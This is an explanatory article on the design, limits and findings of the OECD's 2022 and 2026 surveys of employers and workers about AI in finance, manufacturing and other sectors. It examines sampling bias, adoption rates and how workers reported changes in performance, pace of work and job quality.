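# The OECD AI Surveys of Employers and Workers and the 2023 Employment Outlook

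## How the surveys were designed and whom they represent

The OECD AI surveys of employers and workers are two surveys about artificial intelligence in the workplace, one for managers and one for employees. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly high-income countries that compiles statistics and advises governments, ran them in early 2022 and again in 2026. The first wave covered 2,053 firms and 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lane, Williams and Broecke's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, published in March 2023, presents the main results of that wave.

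In July 2023 the results reached a wider audience through the OECD Employment Outlook, the organisation's yearly report on labour markets. Six of the seven chapters in the 2023 edition, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, are about AI. In Chapter 4, on wages, working conditions and fairness, Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen draw on the surveys. The survey questions are also relevant to the chapters about jobs, skills and the role of unions and employers' associations.

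Much of the earlier research on AI and work studied occupations rather than individual workplaces. Economists scored each occupation by how far the abilities it requires overlapped with things AI had become good at, then checked whether wages or employment had changed differently in the high-scoring occupations. Such scores show where AI could matter, but not whether a particular bank or factory had bought any AI or what its staff thought of it afterwards. Green and colleagues say the reason for the project was that hardly anyone had studied what happens inside organisations when they adopt AI.

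### Two sectors and seven countries

The OECD chose finance (including insurance) and manufacturing because AI was more common there than in other sectors, and because the two employ different kinds of workers. Choosing sectors where AI was more common gave the OECD several hundred firms that used it. If only one firm in fifty had used AI, two thousand interviews would have found about forty such firms, too few to support any finding about what AI had changed.

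This design limits the results to two sectors that were ahead of the rest in adopting AI. The surveys do not cover hospitals, shops, schools or public offices, and their adoption rates do not represent the economy as a whole, for which official business statistics are the better source.

The seven countries are not a random sample of the OECD's membership either. None is Nordic, Asian or Latin American. They are the same countries as in the parallel case studies, except Japan. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Milanez, 2023), the case-study report that shares its main title with the survey paper, acknowledges support from a ministry, research council or institute in each country. Countries seem to have joined because someone there was interested enough to help. An average across the seven is best read as describing only those countries, not the other 31 members.

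### Employers by telephone

Between mid-January and mid-February 2022, a polling firm telephoned companies with 20 or more employees and interviewed a representative of management at each. The list of companies to call (the sampling frame) came mostly from Dun & Bradstreet, a commercial supplier of business data. The final sample included 653 employers in finance and 1,400 in manufacturing.

A telephone interview with a manager is a reasonable way to learn why a firm adopted AI, what it cost and how the firm trained its staff. But one person answers for the whole firm, and in a large manufacturer with a dozen plants that person may not know about every system in use. The survey also leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees, which are most of the businesses in each of these countries, so it would miss a six-person insurance broker that has automated its paperwork.

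The weights then adjust the employers' answers by country and firm size. If large firms made up 40% of the interviews in a country but only 10% of its firms, each large firm's answer would count a quarter as much as it would without weighting, and each smaller firm's answer one and a half times as much. This keeps overrepresented large firms from dominating the result, but it doesn't correct for differences in who responds within a size group. If managers who were proud of their AI were more likely to complete the interview, the weighted figures would be just as biased as the raw ones.

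### Workers from online panels

The polling firm reached workers differently, through access panels, which are databases of people who have said they are willing to answer online surveys for compensation. Panels make it fairly cheap to find several thousand bank clerks and machine operators in seven countries within a month, which would take a great many calls by telephone.

Green and colleagues acknowledge that panels exclude people without internet access, which may make the sample less representative. This matters more in a study of AI than in a study of commuting, for example, because people who stay offline probably differ from others in how they take to new technology. Even among people who are online, those who sign up to fill in web questionnaires for money may well be more at ease with computers than those who don't.

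The weights for workers account for age, education, gender and country, but not occupation. If the panels included too many planners and too few assembly workers with the same schooling, the weights would not correct the imbalance.

The two surveys were meant to complement each other. According to the OECD project's web page, *The impact of AI on the workplace*, the employer survey shows how and why firms bring in AI, and the worker survey captures workers' own experience of using it. But the employers came from a business database and the workers from consumer-style panels, and the published account of the design describes no step that matched workers with their own employers. The surveys therefore allow comparisons between managers and workers in the same sector, but not in the same company. When managers are more or less positive than workers on some point, the two groups may simply be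 describing different companies.

### What counted as AI, and who answered which question

The OECD's general definition of AI at the time, from its 2019 principles on AI, covered any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This broad definition includes fraud-detection models, cameras that spot faulty parts and chatbots. It is also abstract, and the line between AI and ordinary software is hard to see in an office or on a shop floor. *Defining and classifying AI in the workplace*, by Lane and Williams, two of the survey's three authors, provides use cases to help people tell AI from other advanced technologies.

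Answers depend on whether respondents recognise their software as AI, however carefully the interviewer explains the term. The surveys classify a firm as an "AI adopter" if its manager said it used AI. A firm would therefore count as a non-adopter if its manager did not know that its accounting package contained machine learning, and as an adopter if its manager had been sold a simple spreadsheet macro as "AI".

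Workers were classified as AI users or non-users in two steps. They first said whether their company used AI, and those who said it did then chose the statement that best described their own contact with it. Lane (2024), in *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, gives the options: working with AI, managing people who work with it, developing or maintaining it, being managed by it, interacting with it in some other way, or having no interaction. Everyone who chose one of the first five is an "AI user". Those who chose "no interaction" or "don't know", and those who said their company had no AI, are "non-users". The "AI user" group therefore includes both an engineer who builds a scheduling system and a warehouse worker whose shifts the system assigns, though the two could report very different experiences.

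Many of the best-known results come from these smaller groups. Readers can use the chart notes in Lane (2023), *AI 관련 사용자 및 노동자 대상 OECD 조사의 주요 결과*, a summary of the results for a Korean labour journal, to trace who answered each question. Capgemini's *AI and work*, an early article on the surveys, adds the number of AI users and, almost certainly, the number of AI adopters.

| Who answered | Example of a question | Number of respondents |
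|---|---|---|
| All employers | What has stood in the way of adopting AI? | 2,053 |
| AI adopters | Has AI raised or lowered total employment in your company? | 743 |
| Adopters that said AI had changed their skill needs | How did you meet those needs? | 356 (123 in finance, 233 in manufacturing) |
| All workers | Should the use of AI to decide whom to hire or dismiss be banned? | 5,334 |
| Workers in firms that use AI | Which statement best describes your interaction with AI? | fewer than 5,334 |
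| AI users | How has AI changed your performance, enjoyment of work or health? | 2,143 |

Capgemini gives the figure of 743 under a chart of how employers said introducing AI had affected their skill needs, a question that makes sense only for employers that had adopted AI. The figure of 2,143 appears under a chart about AI users, and a second count supports it. Lane reports 1,131 AI users in finance and 842 in manufacturing, a total of 1,973, for a chart that leaves out people who did not know whether their firm had consulted its workers. The difference between 2,143 and 1,973 would be the 170 people who did not know, which is a plausible number.

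Dividing 743 by 2,053 gives 36%, and dividing 2,143 by 5,334 gives 40%. These are unweighted shares of the interviews in two sectors that the OECD picked because AI was common there, so they are not adoption rates.

### How precise the figures are

The usual way to express the precision of a survey is the margin of error. For a percentage p from a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin is

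1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is widest when p is one half. With 743 adopters, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 743), or about 3.6 percentage points. So if half of the adopters gave some answer, the formula puts the true share among all adopters between roughly 46% and 54%. The corresponding margin is 2.1 points for the 2,143 AI users and 8.8 points for the 123 finance firms that told the OECD how they had met new skill needs.

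Estimates for single countries are less precise. If the 743 adopters were split evenly across the seven countries, each would have about 106, giving a margin of error of 9.5 percentage points. Dividing them again by sector would raise the margin above 13 points. Differences between countries in adopters' answers therefore need to be large to be meaningful.

Weighting widens all these margins somewhat, because an answer that counts for a quarter adds less information than one that counts in full. The larger problem, at least for workers, is that the formula assumes random sampling, in which every member of the population has a known probability of selection. The workers came from an access panel, which people choose to join.

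Suppose, for example, that exactly half of all AI users think AI has improved their work, and that these users are 20% more likely than the others to be on a panel. The survey result would then be 54.5% (1.2 divided by 2.2), an error of 4.5 points, which is more than twice the calculated margin. Interviewing 22,000 people would reduce the calculated margin to 0.7 points but leave the error unchanged. Weighting by age or education would remove the error only to the extent that the two groups differ in age or education.

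No one can determine the size or direction of the real error from the survey data alone. A bias of this size would not overturn a lopsided result, such as four workers reporting an improvement for every one who reports the opposite, but it could erase a gap of three or four points between two groups of workers. The employer survey is more reliable because its sample came from a list of companies rather than from volunteers, although refusals can bias a telephone survey in the same way.

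Outside researchers have been able to work with the individual answers, so they can test some of this themselves. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025), for example, uses the answers to compare generations and genders. Such reanalysis can adjust for more characteristics than the published tables do, but it cannot add people who never joined a panel.

### The case studies

Alongside the surveys, the OECD commissioned case studies, which covered fewer firms in more detail. A research team in each of eight countries (the seven surveyed countries plus Japan) recruited firms that had already introduced AI and held semi-structured interviews there, which follow a list of topics but leave room to digress. The teams spoke to workers affected by the technology, managers, personnel staff, developers, the people in charge of introducing the AI, and worker representatives. They held 325 interviews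 across 90 firms, with 147 in finance, 154 in manufacturing and 24 in energy and logistics, which the OECD included because firms in the two main sectors were hard to recruit.

Unlike the surveys, the case studies let a manager and a worker in the same firm describe the same machine. But they are less representative than the surveys, because the teams could choose firms however they liked, including through personal contacts. A company whose AI project had ended in a dispute with its staff also had little reason to take part. Milanez therefore treats the cases as examples of how changes happen, not as representative of all firms.

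They also show what "AI" meant in practice at the time. Lane mentions image recognition that identified a car part from a customer's photograph, a vision system that tracked tools on a factory floor, and a language tool that searched records of past breakdowns for maintenance staff. The fieldwork for the 2022 surveys ended more than nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The uses respondents reported most often were data analytics and fraud detection in finance, and production processes and maintenance in manufacturing. These were mostly systems that a company decided to buy and install. They hardly include a worker opening a chatbot in a browser to draft an email without a management decision. The 2022 questions would have missed such a worker, because anyone who said that their company did not use AI was counted as a non-user.

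### The 2026 wave

More than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers answered the second round of the survey, about four times as many as in 2022. The second round also covered more sectors and used updated questionnaires.

Sources differ on how many countries the second wave covered. The summary of the first policy brief, the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, refers to 14, while *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a report on the first results in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 13. Even with 14 countries, the employer survey reached an average of at least 570 firms per country, compared with about 290 in 2022, so the second wave is better suited to comparing countries.

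It is less well suited to measuring change since 2022. Part of any change in the average across all countries may come from the countries and sectors added in the second wave. A fair comparison would cover only finance and manufacturing in countries that took part both times, with the same minimum firm size and the same way of reaching people in both years. It would also be less precise if any of the original seven countries were missing from the second wave. For example, if the 743 adopters of 2022 were split evenly across the seven countries, leaving out two countries would reduce the number to about 530 and raise the margin of error on the 2022 figure alone from 3.6 to 4.3 percentage points.

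The wording of the questions also changed between 2022 and 2026. In 2022 the OECD asked companies that had adopted AI whether it had increased or decreased their employment. In 2026, as Kommersant describes it, employers reported whether their headcount had changed over the past year, and those with a change said what part AI had played. A manager whose company had cut jobs because of AI in 2019 could truthfully answer "decreased" to the first question and "no change" to the second. The questions about workers' fears concerned losing one's job to AI within ten years in 2022 and within one year in 2026.

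## How many firms use AI, and what official statistics add

Few firms used AI at the time of the 2022 wave. In the introductory chapter of the Employment Outlook 2023, Broecke put the share in the single digits overall and at about one in three among large firms. By 2025, the overall share was 20%, according to official statistics.

In the 2022 wave, 36% of interviewed employers were AI adopters. This share is much higher than in official statistics because the OECD chose the survey's two sectors for their AI use and left out the smallest firms, which use AI less.

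### What firms used AI for, and why

In 2022, the main uses of AI were data analytics and fraud detection in finance, and production processes and maintenance in manufacturing. Fraud detection and maintenance often work in much the same way. A model learns the normal pattern from records of past card payments or motor vibrations, then flags new payments or readings that depart from it so that a clerk or technician can check them.

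Text analysis and language generation have since become firms' most common uses of AI, and many firms also use it to automate workflows, according to Tilo (2026), in *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms*. A manager who says in 2026 that the company uses AI may therefore mean only that it subscribes to a chatbot.

Broecke reports that employers' main reasons for investing in AI included improving worker performance and reducing staff costs. These aims can affect staff differently. A bank that wants each loan officer to assess more applications may keep all its loan officers, while one that wants a smaller payroll will not. In the case studies, a works council member (an elected staff representative) at a car-parts maker gave another reason, that a company that does not adopt new technologies will eventually cease to exist.

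### What stood in the way

High costs were the most common barrier, cited by 55% of employers in the combined figures for the two sectors, followed by a lack of skills (42%), doubts about the technology (32%) and government regulation (22%). All four figures appear in Pearson (2025), *Reaping and sharing the benefits of AI in the workforce*.

Interviewers read out each obstacle and asked whether it had ever been a barrier to adopting AI in the company. Employers could say yes to several, which is why the percentages add up to 151. Interviewers asked all employers, including those that already used AI, so a firm that put off buying a system in 2019 because of its price and then bought it in 2021 could truthfully count cost as a barrier.

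The OECD itself has misdescribed this result. The text of its policy brief *AI and skills* says that around 40% of employers who had not yet adopted AI gave skills as the main reason. But the note under the brief's chart says that all employers were asked the question, and the wording it gives doesn't ask for a main reason. Lane confirms that the question went to all employers in both sectors. The correct reading is that about four in ten employers had at some point found a lack of skills to be an obstacle.

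Lane also gives most of the figures by sector:

| Barrier | Finance | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| High costs | 53% | 58% |
| Lack of skills | 41% | 43% |
| Government regulation | 25% | 19% |

The combined percentages match simple averages of the two columns, so finance counts as much as manufacturing despite having fewer than half as many interviews. The six-point gap between the sectors on regulation exceeds its margin of error, which is about four points assuming simple random samples. The two-point gap on skills is well within its margin. Regulation could plausibly weigh more on banks and insurers, which have their own supervisors.

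"High costs" is a vague answer because the survey did not separate the price of the software from that of the computing and data work needed to run it. Broecke suggests that employers may have meant both. Trying AI has since become cheaper, as a firm can now use a chatbot for a small monthly fee or for free, but connecting AI to a company's own records and machinery still takes money and skilled people. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026), an article on the OECD's latest digital report, still lists implementation costs, scarce skills and trouble fitting AI into existing systems as obstacles.

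### How official statistics count AI

The official figures come from surveys of how firms use information and communication technology (ICT). The OECD publishes a model survey, and national statistical offices put the questions to firms. The OECD working party that develops the common standards, long known as MADE (Measurement and Analysis of the Digital Economy), is now the Working Party on Digital Economics, Measurement and Analysis.

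Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, supplies the OECD with results for the countries in the European statistical system, and the OECD collects them from ten other countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea and the United States. The notes to the resulting database, the OECD's *ICT Access and Use by Businesses*, describe 51 indicators, only a small share of which concern AI.

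Eurostat's survey lists technologies, such as software that analyses text, recognises speech or images, generates language or automates workflows, and counts a firm as a user if it has at least one of them, rather than relying on the firm's own idea of what AI is. A manager who would say "no" to a general question about AI might still report the speech recognition software in the company's call centre. But a list can go out of date, and countries have not all used the same one. *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys* (2021), an OECD review of the early questionnaires, discusses why results from different countries are hard to compare. *An overview of prior research on the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, also from the OECD, suggests that measurement accounts for part of the differences between countries.

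The surveys cover firms with ten or more employees. About 7% of these firms used AI in 2021, according to OECD figures. The OECD's *AI use by individuals surges across the OECD* (2026) reports that the share rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. The OECD calls the latest growth of 42% a moderation. The growth rate did fall, but the increase in percentage points was slightly larger in 2025 (6.0) than in 2024 (5.5).

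The OECD suggests that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot contributed to the rise. The timing is consistent with this, but the adoption rate alone cannot show which tools were responsible.

The OECD's most recent overview, the *OECD Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026*, came out on 5 November. It uses the same 2025 estimates, which Gibson cites as 20% for all firms with ten or more employees and 52% for those with 250 or more.

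### The two sources side by side

| | OECD AI surveys | Business ICT statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Employers from a commercial business list; workers from access panels | Firms in official, broadly representative surveys |
| Sectors | Finance and manufacturing in 2022; more in 2026 | Most of the business sector, but not financial services |
| Smallest firm | 20 employees (2022 employer survey) | 10 employees |
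| Respondent | A manager and, separately, workers | Someone answering for the firm; no workers |
| Frequency | 2022 and 2026 | Yearly in much of Europe since 2023; less often in some other countries |
| Content | Reasons for adopting AI and its effects on jobs, skills, pay and job quality | Whether firms use AI and which kinds, with some questions on obstacles |

Official statistics mainly show how common AI is. The OECD AI surveys add what employers that have adopted AI and workers who use it say it does. The countries surveyed differ between waves. For 2026, the OECD's project page lists 11 countries for the employer survey and 13 for the worker survey, and Canada and France, two of the original seven, are no longer included.

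The official figures leave out financial services, so they offer no benchmark for the finance half of the 2022 wave. They do cover manufacturing, where 19.1% of firms used AI in 2025, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. That is slightly below the average for all firms, and lower than the choice of sector might suggest. Use was highest in two sectors that the 2022 wave did not cover, information and communication (57.3%) and professional and scientific services (36.8%).

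Measured AI adoption can depend heavily on which firms are sampled. In a separate OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms in late 2025 and early 2026, 61% used at least one AI application, compared with 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized ones in the official figures for 2025. The likely reason, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD Report*, is that the survey reached its 2,018 respondents through online platforms, so it drew firms that were more digital than most. Surveys of executives can also give high rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), for example, found 69% adoption in four countries. Such figures are comparable with the official 20% only if the surveys cover similar respondents and define AI use in similar ways.

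### Large firms, small firms and productivity

Official surveys are large enough to divide firms by size. ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from the International Council for Small Business, gives OECD figures for two years:

| Firm size | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 17.5% |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% |

Between 2023 and 2025, the gap in AI use between large and small firms widened from 23 to 35 percentage points but narrowed in relative terms. Large firms were more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023, and three times as likely in 2025.

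The same ambiguity affects the Outlook's projection for 2030. Gibson reports that the rate among large firms could then be nearly 80% higher than the average. On this measure the gap would shrink by about half rather than grow, since the rate among large firms was almost 160% higher than the average in 2025 (52.0 divided by 20.2 is about 2.6). The gap would still be considerable. For example, if half of all firms used AI, almost nine in ten large ones would.

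Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, found that the mix of sectors does not drive the higher uptake of AI among large firms. They used data from 15 countries to test whether large firms use AI more because they cluster in the sectors where it is most useful.

Their paper builds on *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023), which analysed official firm surveys in 11 countries. The OECD wrote common statistical code, and experts in each country ran it on their own survey, so the researchers could compare results without pooling firms' records. Only three of the countries (France, Germany and Ireland) were also in the 2022 wave of the OECD AI surveys, according to the country list in the researchers' own summary, *Firms' use of artificial intelligence*, reposted by Naked Capitalism (2023).

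Calvino and Fontanelli found AI more widespread in large firms and, to some extent, in young ones. Firms that used AI also tended to be more productive, especially the largest. They estimated productivity from the turnover and employment recorded in the surveys. This measure is rough because a wholesaler that resells expensive goods can have high sales per worker without adding much value.

In slides on the study, Calvino attributes the productivity gap in most cases to selection, meaning that more digital and competitive firms take up AI. For example, a manufacturer with well-kept data, fast internet and trained engineers can install AI most easily, but it would probably outperform its rivals without AI. The gap therefore does not mean that AI made these firms more productive.

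Selection also affects the OECD AI surveys. The managers who described the effects of AI in 2022 worked for early adopters, which probably had better data and more skilled staff than firms that adopted AI later. Even if every answer was accurate, a small firm that buys the same software in 2026 may not get the same results.

### From a share of firms to a share of workers

The share of firms that use AI can differ widely from the share of workers who use it. Imagine 100 firms, 90 with 20 employees each and ten with 1,000 each. If 15 of the small firms and five of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 20%, but those 20 firms employ 5,300 of the 11,800 workers, or 45%. The share of all workers who use AI is then 4.5% if one in ten employees at those firms works with it, and 36% if eight in ten do.

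Some people use AI in firms that do not report having any, so surveys of workers are a necessary check. A European Central Bank survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries found that the share of euro-area workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026). The OECD's January 2026 figures show that 41.1% of employed people used generative AI, but that includes use outside work.

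The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey interviewed a random sample of workers face to face, unlike access panels, which rely on volunteers. An OECD paper combined it with the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills to see how work had changed since about 2011 in occupations whose tasks overlap more with what AI can do. Monotonous tasks had increased less in these occupations, and some information-processing tasks had become frequent more quickly. Rising education levels seemed to matter more than AI for some of the changes. The results describe the content of jobs but do not show how many workers use AI.

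With a figure for how many workers use AI, one can put the users' answers in proportion. The calculation is

share of all workers reporting a benefit = share who use AI × share of users reporting a benefit.

About 80% of AI users in the 2022 wave said AI had improved their performance. If one worker in five used AI (a figure chosen only for illustration), 16% of all workers would report better performance because of AI. Another 4% would use AI but report no improvement, and the remaining 80% would not use it.

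The calculation works only if the users in both figures are similar. Lane reports that AI users in the 2022 wave were more likely than non-users to be young, male and university-educated. They also all worked in finance or manufacturing. Applying their 80% rate of reported improvement to the European Central Bank's 52% would give 42% of workers, but half of the users in the Bank's figure have taken up AI since 2024. If only half of these newer users reported an improvement, the result would be 34%.

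## What AI users said about performance and job quality

Over 80% of the people who worked with AI in early 2022, in both finance and manufacturing, said it had improved their performance. Most also said they enjoyed their work more. But about three-quarters said they worked at a faster pace than before, and one in five said they had less control over the order of their tasks. Green and colleagues report these answers in Chapter 4 of the Outlook.

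The OECD doesn't always make clear which group gave the answers it reports. The summary of its 2024 policy paper *Using AI in the workplace* refers to "four in five workers", although only AI users were asked. The table gives the group for each result. Its last four rows come from the OECD's web page on AI and work, and the others come from Chapter 4.

| Answer | Who gave it | Finance | Manufacturing |
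|---|---|---|---|
| AI has raised worker productivity | Employers | 57% | 63% |
| AI has lowered worker productivity | Employers | 8% | 5% |
| AI helps me make decisions | AI users | 70% | 56% |
| AI has improved my mental health | AI users | 54% | 55% |
| I have more control over the order of my tasks | AI users | 58% | 59% |
| I have less control over the order of my tasks | AI users | 20% | 21% |
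| I work at a faster pace | AI users | 75% | 77% |
| My manager treats me more fairly | AI users | 45% | 43% |
| Data collection puts me under more pressure to perform | Workers whose data AI collects | 62% | 56% |
| I worry about my privacy | Workers whose data AI collects | 62% | 51% |
| I worry that AI collects too much of my data | Workers whose data AI collects | 58% | 54% |
| I worry that the data will lead to decisions biased against me | Workers whose data AI collects | 58% | 51% |

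### Performance

The OECD counted "improved a little" and "improved a lot" together, so the 80% figure measures how many people noticed a gain, not how large it was. It would include both a clerk who saves five minutes a day and one who has doubled her output.

Three studies that Green and colleagues review did measure the size of gains against a comparison group. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support staff who received suggested replies from a generative AI tool. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. Those with the tool resolved 14% more calls an hour. Noy and Zhang gave business professionals two writing tasks and suggested ChatGPT to a random subset before the second. This group finished sooner and wrote better. Peng and colleagues found that programmers with the coding assistant Copilot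 completed a task over 50% faster than a control group. The least experienced or weakest participants generally gained most.

These results make the survey answers more plausible, but they concern generative AI on a few chosen tasks. In 2022, AI users mostly worked with older kinds of AI, such as systems for fraud detection and predictive maintenance.

Firm-level data from the same period show much smaller productivity gains. Using 2018 data from a US Census Bureau survey, Acemoglu and colleagues found a modest positive effect of AI on labour productivity that they could not distinguish from zero. Babina and colleagues found that US firms that invested more in AI grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment over eight years was associated with 20.3% higher sales and 21.7% higher employment. Since employment grew about as fast as sales, sales per worker did not change.

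Both kinds of evidence can be right. Suppose a tool makes a tenth of a firm's staff 14% more productive at tasks that fill half their day. They could all truthfully report better performance, yet output per worker across the firm would rise by only 0.7% (0.1 × 0.5 × 14%). Ordinary differences between firms would easily hide an effect of that size.

### Enjoyment and health

Across the two sectors, 63% of AI users said AI had increased their enjoyment of their job a little or a lot. One likely reason is that AI took over dull work. More than half of employers in each sector said AI had automated repetitive tasks, roughly twice as many as said it had created such tasks.

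The OECD case studies show how this happened. At a British financial services provider, a chatbot began to answer customers' most common questions, so staff dealt with a wider range of problems. One of them said her work was "more interesting, definitely". At an Austrian manufacturer, workers used to control a machine for straightening steel rods themselves, at some risk of accidents. After the firm put AI in control, they monitored the machine from behind a barrier. Milanez concludes that less tedium, more engagement and better physical safety may be the strongest argument for AI from a worker's point of view.

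In manufacturing, over 60% of AI users reported better physical health. The improvement was much smaller in finance, where few jobs are dangerous. This difference makes the answers more credible, because if AI users had ticked "improved" for everything, both sectors would have reported similar benefits to physical health. Nakavachara found the same pattern in the individual answers. Manufacturing workers were 17 percentage points more likely than comparable finance workers to report better physical health, but no more likely to report better mental health or enjoyment.

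The results of an earlier poll were also positive. In June 2018 the polling company Ipsos interviewed over 6,000 workers in six countries, five of which were later included in the OECD's 2022 surveys. In every country at least 59% said AI had been good for their well-being at work.

### A faster pace, and whether it means stress

More than five times as many AI users said that AI had increased their pace of work as said it had reduced it. A faster pace often came with more control over the order of tasks, so Lane, Williams and Broecke do not treat this as proof of more stress. In the OECD's framework for job quality, pace is a demand on the worker and control is a resource for coping with demands. An underwriter who handles more files a day but decides which to take first may be no more strained than before.

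This argument gives no reassurance for the substantial minority of AI users who reported a faster pace of work without more control. In finance, 75% of AI users reported a faster pace and 58% reported more control, so at least 33% must have reported both, and between 17% and 42% reported a faster pace without more control. The figures for manufacturing are almost the same.

There is also some direct evidence of stress. Yamamoto (2019), who surveyed over 10,000 workers in Japan, found that both job satisfaction and stress were higher where firms had adopted AI or planned to. Workers at these firms had less routine work but more complex work. In the OECD case studies, people reported higher performance targets, the strain of learning new systems and worries about monitoring. Some had lost the easy tasks that used to give them a rest. A developer at a Canadian manufacturer had left some of those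 tasks unautomated for this reason, but Green and colleagues doubt that all firms take such care.

### Who gained less

Men, graduates and people born abroad were the most positive about AI's effect on their performance and enjoyment. In finance, under 40% of women and under 40% of workers without a degree reported better mental and physical health.

Occupation explains about a quarter of the gap between men and women, according to *Who will be the workers most affected by AI*. More of the men were managers and professionals, who tend to like AI, and more of the women were in clerical, service and sales jobs. The rest of the gap remains after Lane allows for age, education, sector, country of birth and general attitude to technology. Women may have had worse tools or duller tasks within the same occupation, or men may have been readier to report success. Lane mentions research in which men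 were among the groups most likely to overstate their computer skills.

In Nakavachara's sample, 57% of men and 45% of women said AI had improved mental health. She reports that women had the larger gain, but she is comparing women who use AI with women who do not, and men with men. The estimated difference between users and non-users is 11.9 points for women and 9.7 for men, which is too close to show which group gained more.

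Workers under algorithmic management were also less positive, especially about their own performance. Only 6% of workers in finance and 7% in manufacturing said that AI managed them. In finance, 85% of them reported a faster pace, compared with 74% of other AI users, but in manufacturing the two groups hardly differed (76% and 78%). In the managed group, 23% in finance and 31% in manufacturing had lost control over the order of their tasks. The percentages for this group are probably based on only one or two hundred people per sector. That is enough to take the difference in pace in finance seriously, but the result for control in manufacturing is borderline.

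People can only report algorithmic management if they know about it. Workers probably know when an app sets their shifts, but they may not know when a supervisor consults an AI-generated ranking before awarding bonuses. In a separate OECD survey, between 76% and 81% of managers in four European countries, and 90% in the United States, said their firm provided at least one algorithmic management tool. That survey also counted software without AI, but the contrast with 6% and 7% is so large that many workers were probably unaware of such tools.

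### Data collection, trust and consultation

The table's figures on data worries cover only workers who said their company's AI collected data on them or on how they did their work, which was 49% in finance and 39% in manufacturing. If 62% of that group in finance worried about their privacy, they make up about 30% of the finance workers who answered the question about data collection. The corresponding figure for manufacturing is 20%.

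Worry about bias is more widespread. Lane reports that about half of all workers surveyed, whether or not AI collected their data, were seriously worried that such data collection would lead to decisions biased against them. The share was only slightly higher among workers whose data AI did collect, so the worry does not seem to come mainly from experience. Younger and foreign-born workers were the most concerned.

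In each sector, over 40% of AI users thought their manager had treated them more fairly since AI arrived, while around one in ten thought they had been treated less fairly. The OECD reports that many workers trusted their employers with the introduction of AI, and that outcomes were better where firms had trained or consulted their workers.

Training and consultation may well improve the results of AI, but the survey cannot establish that they do. A profitable, well-run insurer is more likely to train its staff, ask their opinion and buy software that works, and its staff might have been just as pleased with the software without being consulted. Workers who like a new system may also be more likely to remember being asked about it, which could produce the same pattern.

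An OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms tested consultation more directly. Workers tried out a simulated algorithmic management system, whose settings the researchers could change to favour productivity or job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version that they thought kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better. The study shows one way consultation could help, although it covered only three firms and tested a simulation rather than long-term use at work.

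### The unions' objections

The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents trade unions at the OECD, responded on the day the Outlook came out. TUAC (2023) welcomed the surveys but warned of "strong positive biases", because the surveys reached early adopters and people who had kept their jobs. It found the OECD's tone too optimistic in places. In its view, constant monitoring against targets endangers workers' mental health, and employers can use the data to detect and obstruct attempts to form a union. TUAC's remedy is collective bargaining over how firms introduce AI.

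TUAC's claims about the pace of work go beyond what the survey supports. It writes that the share of workers reporting faster work "rises" among those managed by AI to 85% in finance and 76% in manufacturing, but the manufacturing figure is slightly below the 77% for all AI users in that sector. The evidence it cites of stress under algorithmic management concerns delivery drivers and warehouse staff, whom the 2022 wave did not cover.

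Employers' views were also mixed. Almost half thought AI would help workers with disabilities, but employers were more likely to expect it to harm older and low-skilled workers than to help them. In the OECD's survey on algorithmic management, managers said the tools improved their decisions but complained that it was unclear who was accountable for those decisions, that the tools' logic was hard to follow and that workers' health lacked protection.

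### Testing the answers

TUAC's point about people who had kept their jobs is serious, and Green and colleagues also make it in their notes. Someone who left because AI had made the job unbearable would not be among the AI users describing that workplace. They might still be on the panel, but would answer about a new employer.

If everyone who left had been made worse off, counting them would reduce the share reporting more enjoyment from 63% to half if there were 26 leavers for every 100 AI users in the survey. The same drop to half would take 60 leavers for performance, which starts at 80%, and eight for mental health in finance, which starts at 54%. The case studies contain little evidence of redundancies, since firms mostly moved people to other work or didn't replace those who retired. It is therefore hard to believe that there were 60 leavers for every 100 users, but eight is possible,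 particularly as workers whom a firm had moved away from AI would no longer count as users.

The answers also depend on memory. To answer "How do you think AI has changed how much you enjoy your job?", people have to remember their job before AI and separate the effect of AI from that of a new boss or a pay rise. Their general mood probably affects their answers too. In Nakavachara's analysis, workers who were satisfied with their jobs were 19 points more likely than others to say AI had improved mental health, a larger difference than the 11 points between AI users and non-users. AI may have made some of them satisfied, but it is at least as likely that contented people give more positive answers about everything.

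Nakavachara compared AI users with non-users among 2,917 workers in firms with AI. Users were 20 points more likely than non-users to report more enjoyment, after allowing for job satisfaction and other characteristics. But non-users are an imperfect comparison group because they were asked how they thought AI had affected "workers in your company", while users described the effect on themselves. She also counted "don't know" as no improvement, and non-users had more reason to give that answer. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore exist only because people know their own jobs better than their coworkers' jobs. A proper test would measure the same people before and after their firm introduced AI, and compare them with similar people whose firm did not.

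### Newer surveys

The first brief from the 2026 wave covers employment, hiring and job security, but not job quality. Other 2026 surveys cover more sectors than the OECD did in 2022, and a period when far more people used AI, but their questions are mostly about output and time.

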